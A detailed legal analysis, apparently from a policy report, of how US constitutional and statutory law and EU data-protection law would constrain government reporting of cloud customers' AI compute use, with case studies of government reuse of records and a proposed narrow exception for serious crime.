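Governments routinely make businesses keep records and report some of them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court found that the record-keeping duty was not itself a search, and that banks had to report limited information about transactions they had taken part in. A cloud company reporting runs above 10^26 operations would be in a similar position.

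The precedent gives less support to a low threshold. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. The Court also did not decide the depositors' own Fourth Amendment objection to the cash reports, because they hadn't shown that they made transactions large enough to report. A compute threshold low enough to include small customers would raise both issues.

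Inspections on demand are harder to defend than reports. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, cars and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. Owners who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the inspection requirement, but left the record-keeping duty in place. It held that owners must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty.

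Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection, but the Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Cloud computing isn't regulated nearly as heavily. Congress might change that for AI developers by placing government evaluators inside their companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. A bill would be more likely to survive in court if it let companies challenge particular demands for records.

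The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, not their guests. A cloud company willing to cooperate could waive the same right, so customers need a statute to protect them.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives records of compute use some protection. It covers "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out chips fits that definition. A developer that uses only its own data centre isn't serving the public, so the Act doesn't protect its records.

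Under the Act, investigators need different legal orders for different records. With a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's approval, they can get a customer's name, address, payment details, network addresses and session times. For other non-content records they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. It isn't clear whether chip-hours require a subpoena or a court order, because a court could treat them either as session times or as something more detailed. Second-by-second telemetry almost certainly requires at least the court order. To record the source and timing of network traffic as it happens, investigators need a separate order under the law on pen registers, devices that log dialled numbers.

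For remote computing services, the Act lets investigators obtain stored content with a subpoena or the lower-standard court order if they notify the customer, although WilmerHale says that the statute already requires a warrant for stored content. The Sixth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails even when the Act does not, and *Chatrie* is a good argument for extending that rule to other files. The Act also covers material that a service creates by processing a customer's data, so trained weights should get the same protection as the training data.

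The Act also restricts compute reporting. A cloud company may share non-content records with another company, but it may not volunteer them to a government department except in cases such as emergencies. The usual orders don't apply, because a routine report on every large customer isn't part of a criminal investigation. Congress could solve this by authorising the reports in a new law. If a department relied on general emergency powers instead, as Commerce did in 2024, a customer or provider would probably sue.

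### Reports and decryption tools as compelled speech

A cloud company could also object that the government was forcing it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu argues that names, payment details and chip-hours easily pass this test. An assessment of whether a customer's model could help hackers is an opinion, so it would not pass, and courts would demand a much stronger justification for requiring it.

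A later ruling on social media supports this distinction. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Lu's analysis is weakened by the fact that *Zauderer* concerned a lawyer's advertisement, which is a different kind of communication from a confidential report to a regulator. That difference may help the government, since a company that files figures privately isn't delivering a message to its customers.

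Lu argues, more ambitiously, that the government can't make a cloud company write a tool to decrypt its customers' files. Courts have recognised that computer code can be speech. Lu argues that encryption also expresses a company's views on privacy, which the company repeats in its promises to customers. A company forced to build a back door would therefore be expressing the government's view instead of its own, and the government would have to show that the back door was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks the government would fail, because the tool would expose every customer to catch a few, and those few could encrypt their files themselves.

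The precedents for treating a mandated back door as compelled speech are weak. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its best-known opinion on code as speech, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Both that case and *Junger v. Daley* (2000) were about academics who wanted to publish encryption code for others to read. A back door in Amazon's servers would not express Amazon's opinions to anyone, and courts often treat code that only makes a machine work as unprotected. A 1994 statute already requires phone companies to build networks that police can wiretap.

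Lu replies that code can be both functional and expressive, and that the companies' promises give the code a message. By that reasoning, any company could gain a constitutional right by advertising. A bank, for example, could promise never to report cash deposits, then claim that the Bank Secrecy Act was forcing it into hypocrisy. Lu's point about the number of innocent customers exposed is much stronger, and a court could take it seriously under the Fourth Amendment too.

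In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled whether the government could compel that help. The order concerned one phone, so even a ruling for the government wouldn't have justified a tool for reading every cloud customer's data.

### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

Foreign customers have much weaker protection, because foreigners abroad generally can't claim Fourth Amendment rights. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect these foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director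 of national intelligence asked a special court each year to approve their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. Once the court approved the rules, the government could order companies to help. Only foreigners abroad could be targets, but the agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with them.

The law already covered remote computing services. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*, the undisclosed purpose was reportedly to reach data centres. The new wording seems broad enough to cover a company that maintains a building of servers but doesn't run its customers' software.

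The Biden administration said it would use the wider definition only for the kind of business that had prompted it. The Trump administration has made no such promise, and Congress never passed Senator Mark Warner's proposed clarification.

An intelligence agency could use Section 702 to read a foreign military's training data on rented American chips. Section 702 would be a poor basis for routine reports on compute use, because each target must be a foreigner abroad and the purpose must be foreign intelligence. A French hospital's data would probably be of little interest to US intelligence agencies, but if it were, encryption keys held by the hospital would protect the data better than US law.

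Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says that existing orders to companies remain in force until they expire. Companies that obey keep their protection from lawsuits, and the special court can hold a company in contempt for defying an order to comply. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the court approved a year of surveillance in March, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally have to show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

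Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December, and supporters want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds has suggested attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to renew the law this year because he expects the next Congress to insist on a very different version. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages.

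### The process each kind of data requires

The table assumes an American customer of a public cloud company, except in the last row. "Unsettled" means the Supreme Court hasn't decided the point and lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

| Data or duty | Routine report to a regulator | Demand about one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | A statute is probably enough | Subpoena |
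| Login times and network addresses | A statute is probably enough | Subpoena |
| Chip-hours | A statute is probably enough for very large runs; **unsettled** for small customers | **Unsettled**: subpoena or court order |
| Power and other telemetry | **Unsettled** | At least a court order; **unsettled** whether a warrant |
| Source and timing of live network traffic | **Unsettled** | Pen-register order |
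| Code, training data and weights | **Unsettled**, but probably unconstitutional without a warrant | A warrant is safest; **unsettled** whether a subpoena with notice is enough |
| Provider's opinion of what a model can do | **Unsettled**: may be compelled speech | **Unsettled**: may be compelled speech |
| Tool for decrypting customers' files | **Unsettled**, but hard to justify for all customers | **Unsettled** |
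| Communications of a foreign intelligence target abroad | Section 702 doesn't authorise routine reports | Existing Section 702 orders until 17 March 2027, then generally a court order for each target, unless Congress renews the law |

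## Applying European data protection law

The American rules mostly limit what governments may demand, whereas European law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also limits what companies may collect. To see how the GDPR would apply, suppose a new EU law required every cloud company to keep two logs for two years. A customer log would list each customer's name, contact person, payment details and login addresses. A job log would list the chip-hours, dates and hourly power readings of every job above 10^25 operations. The regulator would get a monthly copy of the job log with codes instead of names, and could ask for the name behind any code.

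### When a log entry is personal data

The GDPR protects information about identified or identifiable people, not companies. The number of chip-hours a 50-person start-up uses is therefore not personal data. The same figure is personal data if the customer is a student or a sole trader (someone in business without a separate company), because it describes what one person did.

Company accounts still contain information about people. *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after someone asked the Czech health ministry who had signed its contracts for COVID-19 tests. Iceland's Data Protection Authority explains in *Disclosure of information about individuals acting on behalf of legal entities* (2025) that names, signatures and contact details count as personal data even when someone acts for an organisation. An employee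 who opens a start-up's cloud account therefore has rights over part of the account's record.

Login addresses are less obviously personal data, because they don't contain names. Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner, sued his government for storing the internet address of everyone who visited its websites. The government couldn't tell who was using each address, but internet providers could. The CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) treats such an address as personal data if the website's operator has legal means of getting the information that identifies the visitor. After a cyberattack, for example, the operator could go to the authorities, who could ask the internet provider. An address would not be personal data if identifying the visitor were illegal, or took so much time and money that the risk of identification was insignificant.

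The codes in the job log raise a similar question. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with random codes instead of names, and kept the only means of matching codes to names. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify people by cross-checking other information.

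The regulator in the imagined scheme couldn't use this argument, because it could demand the name behind any code. A university that received the same log for research, with no right to the names, might be able to use it. In draft guidelines from July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, says the same dataset can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

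| Record | Company customer | Sole trader or student |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Usually not personal, though a firm named after its owner is a borderline case | Personal |
| Contact person and login addresses | Usually personal | Personal |
| Chip-hours and dates | Not personal | Personal |
| Power readings | Not personal, unless someone could link them to an individual user | Personal |

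Hardly any individuals would appear in the job log, because a job of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $39 million at the $5.60 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Almost all the personal data would be in the customer log, which covers everyone, so the GDPR would apply mainly to that log.

### Legal basis, minimisation and deletion

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. The cloud company would rely on its legal obligation to keep the logs, and the regulator would rely on its public task. Both grounds require a law that serves a public interest and is proportionate to it, so a letter from the regulator asking for voluntary cooperation would not be enough. Consent wouldn't work as a ground, because customers couldn't refuse.

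In the Breyer case, the CJEU also ruled that Germany couldn't ban websites outright from storing IP addresses to keep their services running. A cloud provider could therefore keep some login records for its own security without the new law, but that wouldn't entitle it to send them to a regulator every month.

The hospital, rather than the cloud company, decides how to use its scans, and the company may process them only on the hospital's instructions unless the law requires otherwise. The scans are also health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. A duty to inspect them would need a substantial public interest and specific safeguards, and a search for large training runs could rarely justify it when data on chip-hours would be enough.

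The principle of data minimisation allows only the data necessary for the purpose. If the purpose is to find large training runs, logging every customer violates the principle, because nearly all customers could never afford such a run. Egan and Heim's design, in which the provider checks identities only as customers approach the threshold, would comply much better. Hourly power readings are also hard to justify if the regulator only wants to know how big a job was.

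The GDPR sets no maximum storage period, but it prohibits keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Keeping records of a training run for two years might be reasonable if the model could cause harm after release. It is much harder to justify two years for the login records of a student who rented four GPUs for a weekend.

### The impact assessment and customers' rights

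Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and large-scale systematic monitoring would probably qualify. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult its privacy regulator before starting. Lawmakers can do one assessment while drafting the law, which generally spares each cloud company from repeating it. That would be better here, because a company can't leave out a data field that the law requires.

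A cloud company would have to tell customers about the scheme at sign-up. The SRB had not told its commenters about Deloitte, and argued that it didn't need to because Deloitte couldn't identify them. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view at the time of collection. A cloud company would likewise have to mention the regulator's monthly copy, even though the copy used codes. It wouldn't have to mention an authority that asked for data in a particular inquiry, because EU law doesn't count such an authority as a "recipient".

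People could also ask to see their records and have mistakes corrected, which would help a sole trader whose computing job the provider had wrongly attributed or measured. They couldn't make the provider delete a record while the law required the provider to keep it. They could object to the regulator's use of their data, but not to the provider's compliance with its legal duty. Lawmakers may restrict these rights, for example to stop a provider from warning a suspect, but only as far as necessary.

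### The rulings on bulk retention

The scheme would also have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 protects private life, home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and pass much the same test of necessity and proportionality as in human rights law. The CJEU has used these articles to strike down or restrict several laws that made companies store everyone's records in case the police needed them.

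| Ruling | Law at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | An EU directive on keeping everyone's phone and internet traffic and location records for 6 to 24 months | Struck down |
| *Tele2* (2016) | Swedish and British laws on similar records | No general retention to fight crime, but targeted retention allowed for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | French and Belgian laws | General retention allowed temporarily, under independent review, against a serious threat to national security |
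| *SpaceNet* (2022) | A German law with limits of 10 weeks for traffic records and 4 for locations | Still unlawful |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | A French system for matching internet addresses to suspected film and music pirates | Allowed, with strict separation from more revealing records |

A government defending the compute logs would argue that these cases don't apply, because most of them rest on the ePrivacy Directive, which covers communications services and not chip rental. The judges objected to phone and internet records because those records reveal people's movements, habits and friends, none of which can be read from a total of chip-hours. The CJEU has also treated plain identity records much more leniently, allowing governments to require their general retention even to fight ordinary crime. EU banks must keep customers' identity documents and transaction records for five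 years after the relationship ends, and a compute log looks more like those records than like a list of phone calls.

Opponents have a good answer in the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling. One of the French laws applied to hosting companies, which store customers' material on their servers. The CJEU found that the ePrivacy Directive might not cover these companies, but it reached a similar result under the GDPR and the Charter. A government can't make them keep personal data about their services generally and indiscriminately. Cloud companies are often hosting companies too. The CJEU also applied this reasoning to air travel in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It ruled that governments couldn't keep every passenger's booking data for five years, and that after six months they could keep only the records of passengers for whom there was objective evidence of a risk.

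The opponents are right that the principle isn't limited to phones, but it would affect the two logs very differently. The job log covers a few large companies chosen by an objective threshold, so it is hardly indiscriminate, and it contains little personal data. In the customer log, names and payment details could probably still be kept as identity records if the retention period were shorter. Keeping login addresses is more doubtful, because the 2024 ruling depended on storing them where nobody could combine them with records that reveal private life, and the imagined customer log puts them next to the name. A third log, recording every customer's network traffic, would probably be unlawful, because traffic analysis can reveal what people ask a chatbot about, which is close to what the judges feared from phone records.

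Calling the scheme a national security measure wouldn't avoid these limits. EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, but the CJEU ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when they make private companies collect or hand over the data.

### What companies can rely on instead

A start-up's booking of 20,000 chips may be its most valuable secret, but the GDPR does almost nothing to protect it. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the CJEU held that Article 8 of the Charter protects a company's data only if the company's official name identifies a natural person.

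Companies have some privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects business premises and correspondence. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The European Court of Human Rights found that this interfered with the companies' rights but was justified. It gave Norway more leeway because the demand targeted companies rather than individuals. The copy also included employees' private emails, so weak protection for a company can expose its staff as well.

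Trade-secret law and the Charter's freedom to conduct a business may help the start-up more, but they mostly restrict what officials do with its figures after collecting them. A compute law should therefore contain its own confidentiality rules. It should also keep the register closed to the public. In 2022, the CJEU struck down a rule that let anyone look up the owners of EU companies, and a public compute register that named owners would face the same objection.

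### Sending the logs to the United States

Most of the largest cloud companies are American, and they might store a log of European customers on servers in the United States or let staff there read it. Either would be a transfer under the GDPR, which requires personal data to remain well protected when it leaves the EU.

The Court of Justice of the EU has twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner. In the second ruling, *Schrems II* (2020), the court found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The court still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contract clauses, but required them to check whether the destination country's law undermines those clauses.

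President Biden responded in 2022 with an order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Commission approved a new Data Privacy Framework on that basis in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, arguing among other things that the new court wasn't independent. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the CJEU the following month.

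The General Court assessed American law as of July 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that the framework relies on. Section 702, one of the powers criticised in *Schrems II*, has since lapsed, although surveillance continues under existing orders. The framework also depends on a presidential order that any president could revoke, so it is a fragile basis for a log that a company must keep for years.

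Keeping the log in Frankfurt would avoid the transfer but not American jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order an American provider to produce data it stores abroad. Encryption with a key held only in Europe would give better protection. The framework covers only American organisations that have signed up to it, so a European regulator would need a separate agreement to send the customer log to the US Commerce Department. For records that aren't personal, such as a start-up's chip-hours, the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to guard against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

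### The AI Act's own compute rules

The EU already collects some compute figures under its AI Act, though from developers rather than cloud companies. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the compute and time used for training, along with known or estimated energy use, and give these details to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

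The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will be reached, and can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding it. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes to be within 30% of the true figure, so developers can comply without second-by-second telemetry.

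This approach collects far less information than the imagined scheme. It requires no customer log, and a student who rents a few GPUs sends nothing to the Commission. But the Commission depends on developers to come forward, whereas a cloud company's records could reveal a developer that hadn't.

Under Article 78, the authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it adequately. EU officials also remain bound to secrecy after leaving their jobs, which partly addresses the worry about regulators who join a competitor.

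These protections are stronger than those in the 2024 Commerce proposal, but they have gaps. Article 78 sets no deletion date, so officials decide when they no longer need the figures. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. A rival who sees a new model on the list can guess that it used more than 10^25 operations, though not how many more.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states, approved amendments to the Act in June 2026. According to Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments simplify compliance for companies and ban "nudifier" apps. They do not appear to change the compute threshold or Article 78.

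### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if someone else could. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when coded data stops being personal.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, opposed both ideas in February 2026. They wrote that the definition should say "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. But when member states moved to drop the new definition, business federations from 11 countries (2026) warned that this would undermine the package's main purpose of simplification.

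The Council sided with the privacy authorities. The position it agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coding data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It would also ease the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

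None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two sides have to negotiate. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), so the result is hard to predict.

The Commission's definition would make little difference to the regulator in the imagined scheme, because the regulator could still demand customers' names. It would matter more to organisations that received the coded log but couldn't demand names, such as an auditor or a research institute. They could more confidently treat the log as anonymous, and so not subject to the GDPR, even if a hacker who stole it could work out who the customers were.

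## Preventing reuse for tax, sanctions and policing

The GDPR's ban on using personal data for incompatible purposes doesn't cover records of a company's chip-hours, and lawmakers can make exceptions to it even for data about people. A tax inspector or an immigration officer could therefore end up using a log made to find dangerous training runs. This is usually called function creep, and it has happened with payment, electricity, tax and census records.

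### Who else would want the records

A tax office could compare what a company spends on chips with the income it declares. It could also use location records, because a company that runs its own servers in a country may owe tax there. Sanctions officials would want to know who owns a cloud customer, in case it is a shell company for someone on their list. Export officials would want the names of Chinese firms renting chips in Malaysia.

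Police could trace a suspect through login addresses and payment details. Immigration officers could use the nationalities and home addresses that Egan and Heim suggested collecting for key staff. An intelligence service could learn about a foreign company's plans from its compute bookings.

There appears to be no public case of a government reusing records made for AI oversight, but this offers little reassurance because few such records exist yet. The closest example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to monitor the health of their chips, and its records are also used in US export audits.

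### How governments reused other records

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment instructions between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used emergency economic powers to demand SWIFT's records in bulk and searched them for payments to terrorists. Newspapers revealed the searches in 2006. In 2010 the EU and the United States agreed to limit the searches to terrorism and to delete unused data after five years. The Commerce Department relied on the same emergency statute for its 2024 proposal on cloud customers.

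Electricity records are the nearest equivalent to chip telemetry, since both show how much power someone used and when. Naperville, Illinois, used smart meters to record homes' electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting this data was a search, because the readings could show when people slept and which appliances they owned. The court still allowed it, partly because the city's utility collected the data for its own purposes and wouldn't give it to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that its conclusion could change if the readings were more frequent or police could get them more easily.

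A monitor that reads a chip's power once a second takes 900 readings in the time Naperville's meters take one. The ruling doesn't apply directly to data centres, because they lack the special constitutional protection of homes. But it suggests that a law keeping telemetry away from police could help the monitoring scheme survive a court challenge.

According to EFF, whose lawyers represented the customers who sued, the utility in Sacramento, California, worked with police for more than a decade to search customers' meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspecting anyone in particular. A state privacy law already prohibited such disclosures, with narrow exceptions. Police regularly requested data for whole zip codes, using a form the utility had drafted with a preprinted "ongoing investigation" statement.

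In *Asian American Liberation Network v. Sacramento Municipal Utility District* (2026), Sacramento County Superior Court ordered the utility to stop handing over data by zip code when there is no ongoing investigation. The court rejected the customers' claim under the state constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief.

High power use can also mislead police. In 2021 officers in the English West Midlands raided what they thought was a cannabis farm and found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. A start-up running GPUs might raise the same suspicion.

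The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used its broadly worded summons power to obtain customer records. In November 2016 it sought permission to demand nine categories of records on Americans who had traded virtual currency through the exchange Coinbase from 2013 to 2015. The request was for a "John Doe" summons, which doesn't name the people under investigation. Coinbase claimed 5.9 million customers, but only 800 to 900 taxpayers a year had filed electronic returns that seemed to report bitcoin trades.

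After Coinbase refused to comply, the IRS cut its demand to 14,355 accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year. The court order in Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase* (2017) gave the IRS access to names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers and transactions. The judge refused passport copies, correspondence and know-your-customer files, which the agency would need only if it found a taxable gain and doubted who the customer was. The government had said it asked for everything at once to avoid returning to court. Coinbase still had to hand over data on about 13,000 customers, according to the law firm Steptoe (2018).

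The IRS had to show only that it had a legitimate purpose and that the records were relevant, not that it suspected any of these customers of wrongdoing. It could send a similar summons to a cloud company. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a customer would pass a $20,000 threshold by renting one H100 for five months.

The IRS's own files have much stronger protection. After Watergate exposed abuses of tax records, Congress barred the agency from sharing those records except under strict conditions (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used it to request the addresses of about 1.28 million people.

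The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS handled ICE's request for taxpayer addresses. The law requires an agency requesting a taxpayer's data to supply that taxpayer's address, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field as a zip code. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and for 42,695 of them it had matched only a name and a taxpayer number. A single ICE employee received all the results, although the law allows disclosure only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.

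In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the IRS's data sharing with ICE (*Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). But in a separate case the following February, the D.C. Circuit (2026) found that the agencies' agreement was probably lawful, because the exception allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the halt because the IRS hadn't followed the exception's conditions, so the sharing could resume if ICE sent proper requests. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that judges on another appeals court suggested in October that the government's use of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns.

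A legislature can also remove the protection altogether. In March 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records through the Second War Powers Act. According to the National Archives' *Asian American and Pacific Islander Records*, the Census Bureau could then provide data on individuals that aided the forced removal of people of Japanese descent. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported findings by the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson that the bureau had helped lobby for the law.

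In August 1943, while the Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt, the Treasury asked the Census Bureau for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau supplied names and addresses, then denied it for decades. The wartime suspension of census confidentiality ended in 1947. According to Fordham University, Seltzer and Anderson concluded that the bureau had broken no law.

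### How the safeguards have held

Laws limiting data sharing between agencies have given people grounds to sue, but the lawsuits came late. Sacramento's programme ran for more than a decade despite a state privacy law, and the IRS had disclosed all 47,289 addresses before a judge stopped it. Both agencies relied on exceptions for investigations, so a compute law should define its exceptions narrowly. Each request should concern one customer and name the case and the investigator, and a person should review it. Raymond reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard criticised the IRS procedure because it "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

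Limits on sharing may also have to apply within a single agency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, proposed in 2024 to require reports on AI training. A ban on sharing with other agencies wouldn't stop the bureau's own export investigators from reading those reports.

A bar on using records as evidence removes one reason to ask for them, but it has to cover every copy. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's copies of its census reports, because the confidentiality law protected only the government's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies in 1962. A compute law would also need to protect companies' copies, since the cloud company and the regulator would often hold the same figures.

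Even then, investigators could use a record as a lead and find other evidence for court. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps and informants, and told agents to conceal how their investigations began. The ban should therefore cover leads as well as evidence. A federal court in Massachusetts took this approach in February 2026, when it ordered ICE not to view, copy or rely on the tax data it had received.

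Once records are deleted, they can't be handed over to anyone who asks for them later. If Coinbase had been allowed to delete its records after two years and had done so, it would have had nothing left from the first 22 months of the period the IRS asked about. Deletion doesn't remove copies already sent to another agency, so recipients should have to delete theirs too. A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted for several months.

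Logging each search lets reviewers find and count misuse, but only after it has happened. A US foreign intelligence court opinion released in 2023 disclosed about 278,000 improper FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data, which reviewers found because the system had kept a record. The SWIFT agreement goes further by letting independent overseers, including some appointed by the EU, block a search before the analyst sees any results.

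Outside auditors can find problems without having the power to fix them. When Europe's data protection inspectors first examined the SWIFT agreement, they reported that the US Treasury's written requests were too abstract to check and that officials had supplied some of the reasons orally, but the transfers continued. Auditors of compute records should be able to suspend an agency's access until it answers their objections.

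Customers can't challenge a disclosure they don't know about. James Harper, a Coinbase customer, complained that the IRS had obtained his records without telling him or giving him a chance to respond. An appeals court rejected his claim because he had voluntarily shared the information with Coinbase, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Bloomberg's *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2025. The compute law itself therefore needs to require that customers be notified. A judge could delay the notice if it would warn a suspect.

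An official who wilfully discloses confidential tax data can go to prison for up to five years, and victims can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge found the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times, which would come to about $43 million. But the government owes nothing if it misread the law in good faith. So far the courts have stopped the sharing and issued warnings. According to FedScoop, the appeals court wrote in September that the IRS was "on notice twice over", so a good-faith defence would be harder to sustain if the IRS broke the law again.

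### A narrow exception for serious crime

A complete ban on reuse would be hard to defend in some cases. Suppose police are looking for a kidnapper who has a cloud account, and the regulator holds a login address that would show where the victim is. Few people would want the regulator to withhold the address because it had been collected to find large training runs. In the Naperville ruling, the court treated a ban on sharing with an exception for court orders as good enough.

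The danger is that exceptions tend to widen. The one ICE used also began as a limited allowance for criminal investigations. A compute law could reduce the risk by allowing reuse only under these conditions:

1. A judge finds probable cause that a named person or company has committed a crime on a short list, such as murder, kidnapping or terrorism.
2. The investigators can't reasonably get the information elsewhere.
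3. The judge specifies the records, and only named investigators may see them, for that case alone.
4. The investigators delete the records when the case ends, and the customer receives notice within a fixed time.

If someone's life were in immediate danger, the regulator could hand over the record at once and justify doing so to a judge within two days. The table applies the rule to six requests, several based on the cases above.

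| Request | Would a judge allow it? |
|---|---|
| Login addresses of a named kidnapping suspect | Yes |
| Every customer who spent more than $20,000, to look for unpaid tax | No, because it names no suspect and tax evasion isn't on the list |
| Home addresses of all foreign staff in the customer files, for deportation | No, for the same reasons |
| Power readings from every small cluster in a city, to find illegal bitcoin mines | No |
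| The owners of a named customer that may be fronting for a banned arms maker | Only if lawmakers put sanctions offences on the list |
| The student who trained a model on censored posts | No, unless the government adds a speech offence to the list |

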